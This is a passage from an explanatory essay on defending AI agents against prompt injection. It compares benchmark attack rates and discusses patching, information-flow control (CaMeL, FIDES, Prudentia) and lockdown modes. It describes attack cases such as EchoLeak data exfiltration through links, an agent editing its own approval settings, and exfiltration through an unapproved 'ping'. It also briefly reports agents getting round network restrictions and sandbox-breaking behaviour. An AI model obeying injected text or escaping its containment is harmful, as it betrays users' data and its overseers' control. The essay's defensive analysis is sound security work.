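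A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which gives the attacker up to 15 attempts, allows a comparison between companies. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces most of the results below, and the figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
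|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which Anthropic released about two months later. Supporters of patching expect this kind of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, however, hardly improved on GPT-5.5, although the company had been retraining its browser agent against new attacks since at least the previous December. The benchmark doesn't test Atlas with its safeguards, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the retraining worked.

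Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1% with a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. In late 2025, Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.5 figures can't be compared with those in the table to measure progress, because the attacks and the number of attempts differed.

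Whether attacks succeed depends just as much on how the model is used. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on the model as a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

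Anthropic has since reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 as a browser agent, across 129 scenarios that the company designed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the newer model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Attack success rates can fall because of added safeguards rather than retraining. In late 2025 Anthropic published results for an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each browser environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and also against its successor, Sonnet 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates were 2.0% and 1.9%, so the entire improvement for these two models came from the safeguards. Opus 4.5 had a lower rate without safeguards, 8.0%, but the safeguards still accounted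 for most of the reduction from 13.8%, bringing the rate down to 1.4%.

Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The improvement he describes fits the figures. Many security experts share his view that general prevention is impossible, but nobody has proved a claim that broad.

### Removing a path and lowering a probability

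A patch to a program can make an attack impossible, while retraining a model makes the attack less likely to succeed. Retraining lowers the probability that the model obeys the instructions in the emails the developer trained on, and may lower it for similar emails. It doesn't necessarily lower it for every email. Even if the average probability falls, an attacker needs only one email for which it is still high.

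Suppose two tricks each work 60% of the time, and 95% of the emails in a test use trick A while 5% use trick B. The developer retrains the model until trick A works only 1% of the time, but doesn't know about trick B. An attacker who uses trick B still succeeds 60% of the time, but the measured attack success rate drops from 60% to about 4%, since 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 4%.

Retraining has one advantage over a patch, which fixes one faulty line in a program but does nothing for a fault elsewhere. A retrained model may also resist attacks that nobody has found yet, though experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

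EchoLeak involved weaknesses of both kinds. Willison calls it a variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, in which private data leaves in the address of a link, much as Alice's account number did. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that a single email made Copilot leak data this way by getting past several defences in turn, including one meant to recognise injection attempts, which was a classifier, and another meant to remove links from the output. The victim didn't have to click on anything, so some part of the system must have requested the address automatically, as the window did with the image in Alice's summary.

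A developer can retrain the classifier on the email that got past it. It will then probably catch that email and similar ones, but the attacker can write another. The automatic request, by contrast, comes from ordinary code. If an engineer changes that code so it never requests an outside address, no email can leak data by that route, however persuasive it is. Engineers can test such a change thoroughly, and with enough effort they could prove it correct.

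Even so, the change closes only one route. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes another flaw in the same assistant, CVE-2026-42824, which researchers demonstrated about a year after EchoLeak. This time the victim had to click on a link, and Copilot could then take text in the link's address as an instruction, search for the victim's data and put it into outgoing requests. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and there were no reports of real attacks. Patching worked in both cases, but it left Copilot prone to following instructions from untrusted sources, the same weakness that the second attack exploited.

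### How SQL injection declined

SQL injection is the standard example of a flaw that engineers largely eliminated, and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses its history as a warning. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s. It peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. After a decade of breaches, better defaults and methods made it rare.

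Those methods included parameterised queries. They fix the cause, so a programmer who uses them doesn't need a list of known attacks.

David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix, so he prefers to see prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that a less privileged user tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he thinks a language model is inherently confusable, so they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. He is especially wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. He suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

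Supporters of patching can read the same history differently. Software had SQL injection flaws for well over a decade, and other classes of flaw for longer, but people kept using it because it was worth the risk. Few people in 2005 thought online shops should close until every database query was safe. Vendors fixed the flaws they knew about while the structural solution gradually spread, and agents may follow the same course.

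This is a good reply to anyone who would ban agents until somebody proves them secure. It is a weaker defence of patching alone, because SQL injection became rare once programmers had a method that removed the cause, not through repairs to one web form after another. Attackers breached many sites in the meantime. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

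### Does training on more attacks make a safer agent?

OpenAI's programme rests on the assumption that a developer who finds more attacks will have a more robust agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this assumption by comparing two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Each tool attacked the same small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

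The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attack methods not used in training, and recorded the success rate of the most successful method. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in 47.5% of the tasks, but the copy trained on 4,282 attacks in 27.5%.

Those percentages amount to 19 and 11 hijacks out of 40 tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates therefore do not show how often an attack would succeed on a typical task.

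The researchers repeated the comparison with another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a simpler kind of training in which the model imitates what it would have done without the attack. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons:

| Model and training | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
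| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Only the first of these differences is large. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so that comparison hardly tests the effect of size. The study is good evidence that a large number of attacks doesn't guarantee a good defence, but much weaker evidence that a larger collection makes the defence worse.

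The likely explanation is that the tools repeat themselves. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by repeating it. Both tools include a measure to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its attacker satisfied this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

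PIPETTE rewards new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A statistical method then reduces the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies, and another language model grades, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explains each new attack. A successful attack gets an extra reward of 1 minus this grade, and an unsuccessful attack gets none. An old trick in new words has a grade close to 1, so it gets almost no extra reward.

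To see how wide a range of attacks each tool covered, the researchers applied the same grade to attacks from a method that none of the tools had used. On Qwen3-4B, the strategies in RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a grade of about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE also had the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks, and produced the most robust model in all four comparisons. Attackers hijacked Qwen3-4B in 8 of the 40 tasks after reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, and in one after imitation. So collecting more attacks helps a developer if the attacks differ in the right way.

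Patching this way can make an agent less useful. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before retraining and 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. A likely reason is that a model trained this way learns to give up whenever a text contains something like a command.

The researchers therefore changed the training as well. Their agent learns to check, before each action, whether the latest text contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. Training also scores individual words, favouring those the model is more likely to write when told to ignore the injected instruction than when told to follow it. Unlike a single score for the whole task, this teaches the model which part of its response went wrong.

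The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before, and fixed attacks on the two small models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average in the main benchmark. The researchers also tested three models against attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task. The stronger of two search methods hijacked gpt-oss-20b in 92.5% of the 40 tasks before retraining and in 10% afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B the rate fell from 70% to 5%, whereas an earlier training method reduced it only to 30%. None of the test tasks had appeared in the training, so the models had learnt something more general than a list of known attacks.

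These adaptive attackers were fairly weak, however, because they used a language model with four billion parameters, far smaller than the ones a serious attacker could get. He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a bigger budget might succeed more often. They haven't compared the grades for variety with human judgements, and they don't claim that a lack of variety fully explains the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

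### What would show that patching converges

Patching converges on a secure system if the remaining weaknesses become steadily rarer and harder to find. A falling attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can't show this, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had started with rates near zero.

More convincing evidence would come from attackers who are free to choose their methods. If an outside team attacked each new version of an agent with the same budget and the best tools of the day, and needed more attempts or hours each time for a first success, that would show that attacks were getting harder. Old attack strategies would also have to keep failing, even when reworded, after later rounds of retraining, and the agent would have to stay useful. Otherwise the developer may only be exchanging one weakness for another, or teaching the agent to refuse.

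The number of undiscovered strategies is harder to measure, but it can be estimated in the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, from the overlap between two samples. Suppose two teams search independently, one finding 40 strategies and the other 30, with 24 in common. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 strategies are also 60% of all strategies, the total is about 50, of which the teams together have found 46. If the overlap were only 6, the estimate would be 200. The method tends to underestimate the total because both teams may miss the same difficult strategies. It also needs a reliable way to decide when two attacks use the same strategy. PIPETTE's grader is meant to do this but has not been validated.

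Little of this evidence exists yet. The fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 covers one step on one benchmark. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and retraining, so they can't say whether a second round would find fewer weaknesses or new ones that the retraining had created. OpenAI runs its loop continuously and may have the relevant figures, but its post doesn't include them.

Even in ordinary code, whether patching converges also depends on who is searching for bugs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, whose team had spent the year fixing bugs that successive Claude models found. Each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2, which arrived in November, roughly doubled its predecessor's results. An agent that has withstood this year's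 attackers would need testing again with next year's models.

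## The case for securing the system around the model, as an operating system does

People run programs that the makers of their operating system have never seen, some of them malicious. The makers therefore design the system so that its security does not depend on the programs. A program can make any request, but the operating system refuses those that the program has no permission to make.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat an agent's model the way an operating system treats a program. The model may request any action, and software outside it decides whether to carry the action out. The paper doesn't count a blocked request as a security violation. The software would block the request whether it resulted from an injected email, an ordinary mistake or a harmful goal of the model's own.

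With this approach, if an administrator removes a permission and changes nothing else, everything that was forbidden before is still forbidden, which retraining can't assure. That advantage disappears if the enforcement fails, as it did when OpenAI's agents got round their network restrictions in July 2026. The paper argues that more robust models are useful because they make fewer bad requests, but that security shouldn't rest on them alone.

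### Five principles and eleven attacks

The paper takes five principles from older security research and uses them to analyse eleven published attacks on agents.

- **Least privilege** means giving a component only the permissions that its task needs. The coding agent Devin had a testing tool that could open any part of its machine to the internet, and an injected web page got it to publish all its files.
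- **Tamper resistance** means that an attacker can't alter the trusted computing base. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so injected text could make it add commands to the list of those that run without approval.
- **Complete mediation** is Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor check every request. In one attack, a model's output contained hidden control codes, which the user's terminal carried out without any check.
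- **Secure information flow** limits where data can go after the agent has read it. Anthropic's Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly not for "ping", a network test that an attacker could use to carry secrets.
- **The human weak link** is the tendency of people to approve requests they don't understand and to set policies too loosely. The paper also applies this principle to an attack in which a web page persuades an agent to paste a command into a terminal, a trick that criminals first used on people.

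According to the paper's summary table, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow and six violated least privilege. No other principle was violated by more than three. This suggests that the software needs to track the data as well as control which tools an agent has.

The analysis is weaker evidence that the principles would have stopped the attacks. Nobody rebuilt the eleven agents and ran the attacks again. All eleven attacks worked, and the paper doesn't compare them with attacks on agents that follow the principles. Ten come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, which is among the paper's listed affiliations. Classifying the attacks also takes some judgement, as two of them are classified differently in the paper's table and text. For several attacks, the proposed defence depends on solving a problem that nobody has solved. Protecting Microsoft's Copilot, for example,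 would take a complete list of safe web addresses, which the paper says is impractical.

### The confused deputy and capabilities

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an incident with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save its debugging output. The company's billing records were in a file in the same directory, and one user gave the compiler that file's name. The user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

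Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used the company's permission to carry out the user's instruction. David C applies the term to language models. Alice's assistant makes the same mistake. The attacker can't read her account number, but he can supply a web address, and the assistant uses Alice's permissions to fill in the number and open the page. A list of what each user may do doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from Alice's assistant and Alice is allowed to open web pages.

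Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are permissions attached to a program or a piece of data that specify what may be done with it. A user who names an output file must then also supply permission to write to it. The user in Hardy's story had no such permission for the billing file, so the compiler could not have written the output there.

Alice's request for a summary would give the assistant one capability to read a single email and another to show her some text. The attacker's email could still contain an address, but it could not give the assistant the capability to open it. If Alice later asked the assistant to send her account number to her bank, that request would come with a capability for that purpose only.

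An ordinary program can keep each name together with its permission. A language model mixes everything it reads, so when it writes an address, its output doesn't show whether the address came from Alice or from the email. The designer must either track the address's source from outside the model or keep the two sources apart.

### Labels that follow the data

Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of tracking in 1976. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels are ordered by how restrictive they are. If a program computes z from x and y, the label of z is

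ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a lattice. Information-flow control consists of assigning such labels, carrying them through every computation and blocking forbidden flows.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. Alice's example works out as follows:

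| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | Trusted | Alice, her bank |
| Attacker's email | Untrusted | Alice, the attacker |
| Web address containing both | Untrusted | Alice |

Two rules use these labels. The first permits a consequential action, such as deleting a file, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second permits data to leave only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. The request for the attacker's page violates both, because the model had already read an untrusted email and the attacker is not on the account number's list of readers.

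The second rule alone would have prevented this leak. But it wouldn't stop an email from getting Alice's files deleted, since deletion sends nothing to anyone. The first rule stops the deletion, but on its own it would let the assistant send out private data whenever only trusted text had influenced the request, on the assumption that Alice intended it.

Language models make the labels much less useful. The only safe label for a model's output is the join of all its input labels, so, as in Gupta's architecture, everything the model writes after reading an untrusted email has to count as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and its effect on Alice is much like that of the fence.

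### CaMeL: a program written before anyone reads the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using two models. One plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted content. The other, which is quarantined, reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the first model sees only the variables' names. For example, it can have the software show the user the variable "summary" without reading the summary itself.

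With this arrangement, an email can no longer change the plan, but it can still change the values the plan uses. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds tracking of those values to deal with this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after what he considered two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, also thought it looked like an important advance.

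Suppose Alice's landlord owes her a refund. She asks her assistant to send her account number to the address in his latest email and to summarise the rest of the email. Based on TechSpot's description of its parts, CaMeL would handle this task roughly as follows.

1. The planning model receives Alice's request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python:

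```
email = get_latest_email(sender="landlord")
address = ask_reader("Where should the number go?", email)
send_email(to=address, body=account_number)
show_user(ask_reader("Summarise this email.", email))
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that this value came from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
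4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the call against a policy, taking into account where the address and the account number came from. It can allow the call, block it or ask Alice to confirm.
5. The quarantined model writes a summary, and the interpreter shows it to Alice.

Suppose an attacker has broken into the landlord's mailbox and sends the injection from the original example. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for opening pages and has never received the number. The planning model has the tools but never reads the email. No line of the program opens a web page, so this attack fails however persuasive the email is.

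The attacker can do better by leaving the plan alone and putting his own address where the landlord's should be. The program then runs exactly as written, with a corrupted value in its third line. If the system used two models but didn't track where data came from, the assistant would send him the account number. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email, so a policy can block private data from being sent there unless Alice approves, though she still has to notice that the address is wrong.

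He can also corrupt the summary, for example by instructing the quarantined model to leave out a rent increase. The policy can't reasonably forbid the call that shows Alice the summary, because she asked for text derived from the email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their system, where an email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A policy that permitted only trusted text would prevent this but would also rule out summaries of any email from outside.

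### How FIDES differs

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program without seeing the email. It would struggle if Alice asked her assistant to do whatever her landlord's email requires, since the right steps depend on what he wrote. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, plans one step at a time and lets the planning model look at untrusted content, though this has a drawback.

FIDES hides only the data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. When a tool returns an email, the software checks each part separately. It may leave a reliable timestamp visible and put the body text in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or to a quarantined model, as in CaMeL.

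The planning model can also open the variable and read the text. From then on the whole conversation is untrusted, and the policies block most consequential actions. The assistant can still answer Alice's question, but it can no longer make a payment by itself.

A third option is to ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. Suppose Alice wants a calendar entry if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. FIDES asks the quarantined model whether any of them does and restricts the answer to yes or no. The answer comes from untrusted text, but it carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planning model read it and still create the entry. The quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still put a false meeting in Alice's calendar,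 but he couldn't turn the request into a bank transfer.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can prevent secret data from flowing directly to an observer. This is a weaker property than noninterference, under which nothing the observer sees depends on the secrets. Here the observer may still learn something about the data by seeing which tools the agent calls.

### What the benchmark found

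AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It checks automatically whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal. Costa and colleagues used an attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools.

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an undefended agent allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21, about as many as the 20 allowed by Tool Filter, a defence in which the model discards unnecessary tools at the start. With the checks switched on, FIDES allowed none. A simpler agent with the same labels and policies, but no way to hide data, also allowed none. The security therefore comes from the checks, and hiding data keeps the agent useful.

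The researchers arrived at these counts after inspecting the results by hand. AgentDojo had recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on. The researchers excluded attacks that the benchmark had counted even though the software blocked the action, and attacks whose actions the policies allowed. They also excluded attacks that only changed the text of an answer, such as one that made the agent recommend a particular place to visit.

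The researchers also used the benchmark's attacks to set the labels, marking a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A company that deploys an agent can't label its data this way, because it has no list of future attacks. The zero is good evidence that the software enforces its policies when the labels are right, but little evidence of how often they would be right in practice.

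The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. "Policies only" means the simpler agent without hiding, and the last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Model and defence | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, policies only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
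| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
| o1, undefended | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| o1, policies only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 more with o1, than an agent with policies only, which shows that hiding data helps. But someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an undefended agent, which completes about 34 points more tasks than FIDES with GPT-4o and 23 more with o1. The gap is smaller under attack, because injections also distract an undefended agent from its task. In the attack test with GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 72% of tasks on average and FIDES 50%.

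Many of the failures are by design. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to read untrusted content before it can choose its next step, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. For example, one banking task is to follow payment instructions in a file, which FIDES refuses to do because an attacker could have written the file. Other failures occur because the model confuses variables or opens them unnecessarily. The more capable o1 made fewer such mistakes, which raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old and newer ones should do better, but they still won't be able to complete tasks that the policy forbids.

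Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, citing both CaMeL and FIDES. They consider the two systems comparable in scope and guarantees. Both systems guarantee protection against injected actions only if their labels and policies are correct.

### Can the agent stay useful?

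A loss of 23 points would be too much for many users. One response is to give the agent a narrower job, since a shop's chatbot, for example, doesn't need to do everything that Alice's assistant can. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) works through ten applications, from simple assistants to software engineering agents, and argues that careful design can give each of them meaningful security without restricting it too much.

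Kolluri and colleagues instead try to recover the lost tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, uses the same enforcement as FIDES but gives the planning model information about the policies and the current label of its conversation. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and which tools it will need afterwards. If opening the variable would block the payment tool, the model can make the payment first or get the information from the quarantined model.

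Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted content, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose Alice receives an email with ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. After reading the email, FIDES would need her approval ten times, whereas Prudentia can ask her once whether she trusts the email.

The researchers also object to the usual comparison. Agents such as GitHub Copilot already ask for human approval before many consequential actions, while benchmarks let the undefended agent act freely and give the defended one no approvals at all. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without any approval, if the undefended agent needed one for every consequential action. With the model o3-mini, the results were:

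| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 24.3% |
| Policies only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With unlimited approvals and the model o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. Prudentia stopped for approval about 19 times in the tasks it completed, roughly half as often as FIDES, which stopped about 37 times.

This argument is convincing for a company whose staff now approve every payment or deletion, because the labels would spare them most of these requests. It will not persuade someone who lets an agent run unattended, because the agent would complete fewer tasks in return for protection from attacks that may never come.

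Endorsement is also risky, because if Alice endorses an email that contains an injection, the agent will treat the attacker's text as trusted in every later step. Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but this follows from their policies and their assumption that a human would stop any harmful action. They acknowledge that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

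They did measure attack success on another benchmark, WASP, in which agents use simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. Across four models, injections diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and site. Prudentia blocked every attack, needed no approvals and always completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, partly because the injected text no longer confused the planning model. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. The agent can do either without reading what anyone else has written, so the benchmark is close to a best case for a defence that hides data.

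Several Microsoft researchers worked on both FIDES and Prudentia, so independent tests would be valuable. Such tests should now be easier to run, because Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers.

### Who writes the policies

A developer who installs FIDES still has to decide which data to trust, who may read it and what each tool may do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assigns the policy to an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer, and says that outside content must never be able to extend it.

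For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues wrote three policies by hand and assigned one to each of 27 tools. Using the same policies for every task kept the work manageable, but the policies are crude. The one for transferring money requires that no untrusted data influenced the decision to pay, but it doesn't check where the recipient's account number came from. If Alice asks her assistant to pay the bill in an email, the assistant can take the account number from a variable, and the policy will permit a payment to whatever account the email names. A stricter policy would block an attacker's bill but also genuine ones, unless Alice approved each payment.

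Policies could instead depend on the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The narrowest policy would let the agent only open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its conversation contains untrusted text. An administrator can't write a policy in advance for every possible request, and few users would write one themselves.

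Someone also has to decide what the rules should refer to. A browser agent works by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks can hardly distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Those messages differ for the two actions, but the rules depend on information from the website's developers.

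A language model could draft the policy from the user's request. If it sees only the request, an email can't influence the draft. But the model may misunderstand the user, and the reference monitor would then enforce the wrong policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists verifying that a policy matches the request among the open problems. A request not to share "sensitive" data, for instance, has no formal meaning until someone specifies which data are sensitive.

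The same lack of a definition hinders proofs about the model itself, but less has to be defined for the system around it. A bank's developers only have to decide, for each of their tools, which inputs may come from a stranger and which need the customer's approval.

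## The case for switching off risky functions: lockdown modes

Most people who use an assistant will never write a security policy for it, but they can turn some of its functions off. A lockdown mode is an optional setting that disables functions an attacker could use, making the product less convenient. Apple introduced one for the iPhone and its other devices in 2022, and OpenAI added a setting with the same name to ChatGPT in 2026.

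### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* calls the setting an "extreme protection" for the very few people sophisticated attackers might target because of who they are or what they do. The main threat to them is mercenary spyware, which private companies develop and sell to governments. Fortune (2022) reports that several news organisations had linked software from the largest seller, Israel's NSO Group, to attempted and successful hacks of 37 journalists' phones.

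Such spyware often relies on a flaw that Apple doesn't yet know about, so users have no patch to install. In 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that NSO's Pegasus spyware was getting into iPhones through specially made PDF files sent as messages, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. This was a zero-click attack, meaning the owner didn't have to open or approve anything.

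Lockdown Mode restricts the functions through which a stranger can reach the phone:

- The Messages app blocks most attachments other than certain images, video and audio, and turns off links and link previews.
- FaceTime blocks calls from anyone the user hasn't called in the past 30 days.
- The web browser blocks some complex web technologies, so certain sites load slowly or don't work properly.
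- The phone stops using 2G networks and no longer joins insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically. Its owner has to unlock it before connecting it to a computer or accessory.
- Nobody can install new configuration profiles, which are files that change a device's settings.

Ordinary calls, plain text messages and emergency calls still work. Users can also exempt a website or app they trust from the browser restrictions.

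### Why removing functions helps

The attack surface of a system is every place where an attacker can try to get in. A patch removes one known flaw from it, while switching off a function puts every flaw in that function's code out of the attacker's reach, including those nobody has found. There are many such flaws. Apple's iOS 27.2 update of October 2026 fixed 163 vulnerabilities, and Apple knew of no attack that had used any of them.

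Suppose a stranger's message can reach ten pieces of code on a phone, and each has an independent 20% chance of containing a flaw the stranger can exploit. The chance that he can exploit at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If the owner switches off seven of the ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. The owner can achieve this reduction without finding any flaws, but the phone is still far from secure.

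Turning functions off also helps while users wait for a patch. On 28 September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in the code that draws images and documents. Attackers may already have used the flaw against specific people. iTnews reports that owners of iPhones from 2018 had to wait another four weeks for the fix.

Apple's setting leaves some code exposed. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Is Lockdown Mode for iOS and iPadOS* points out that the phone still displays images attached to messages and that the setting doesn't change how other companies' apps work. NSO exploited a flaw in one such app, WhatsApp, in 2019. The Alliance therefore expects the mode to make attacks harder but not impossible.

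### The record since 2022

In March 2026 Apple told the news site TechCrunch that it was not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) also cites some independent evidence from Citizen Lab, which has seen the mode block two attacks, and from Google, which found that some spyware stops its attack when it detects that the mode is on.

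This is a good record, but it is much weaker than a proof. Spyware hides itself, so some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed. Nobody outside Apple knows how many people use the mode, and not even Apple knows how many of them attackers have tried to hack. If the two blocked attacks were the only attempts, they would be weak evidence, because even attacks that succeed 78% of the time have about a 5% chance of failing twice in a row. Spyware that stops when it detects the mode is good for the phone's owner, but it never tests the restrictions.

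But one successful attack is enough to show that the mode can fail. On 3 November 2026 Calif, a Californian security company, posted a video that appears to show one. In the video, the user of an iPhone in Lockdown Mode accepts a malicious PDF from a nearby device, and Calif's software then removes Apple's restrictions on the phone. The software remains after the user updates the phone.

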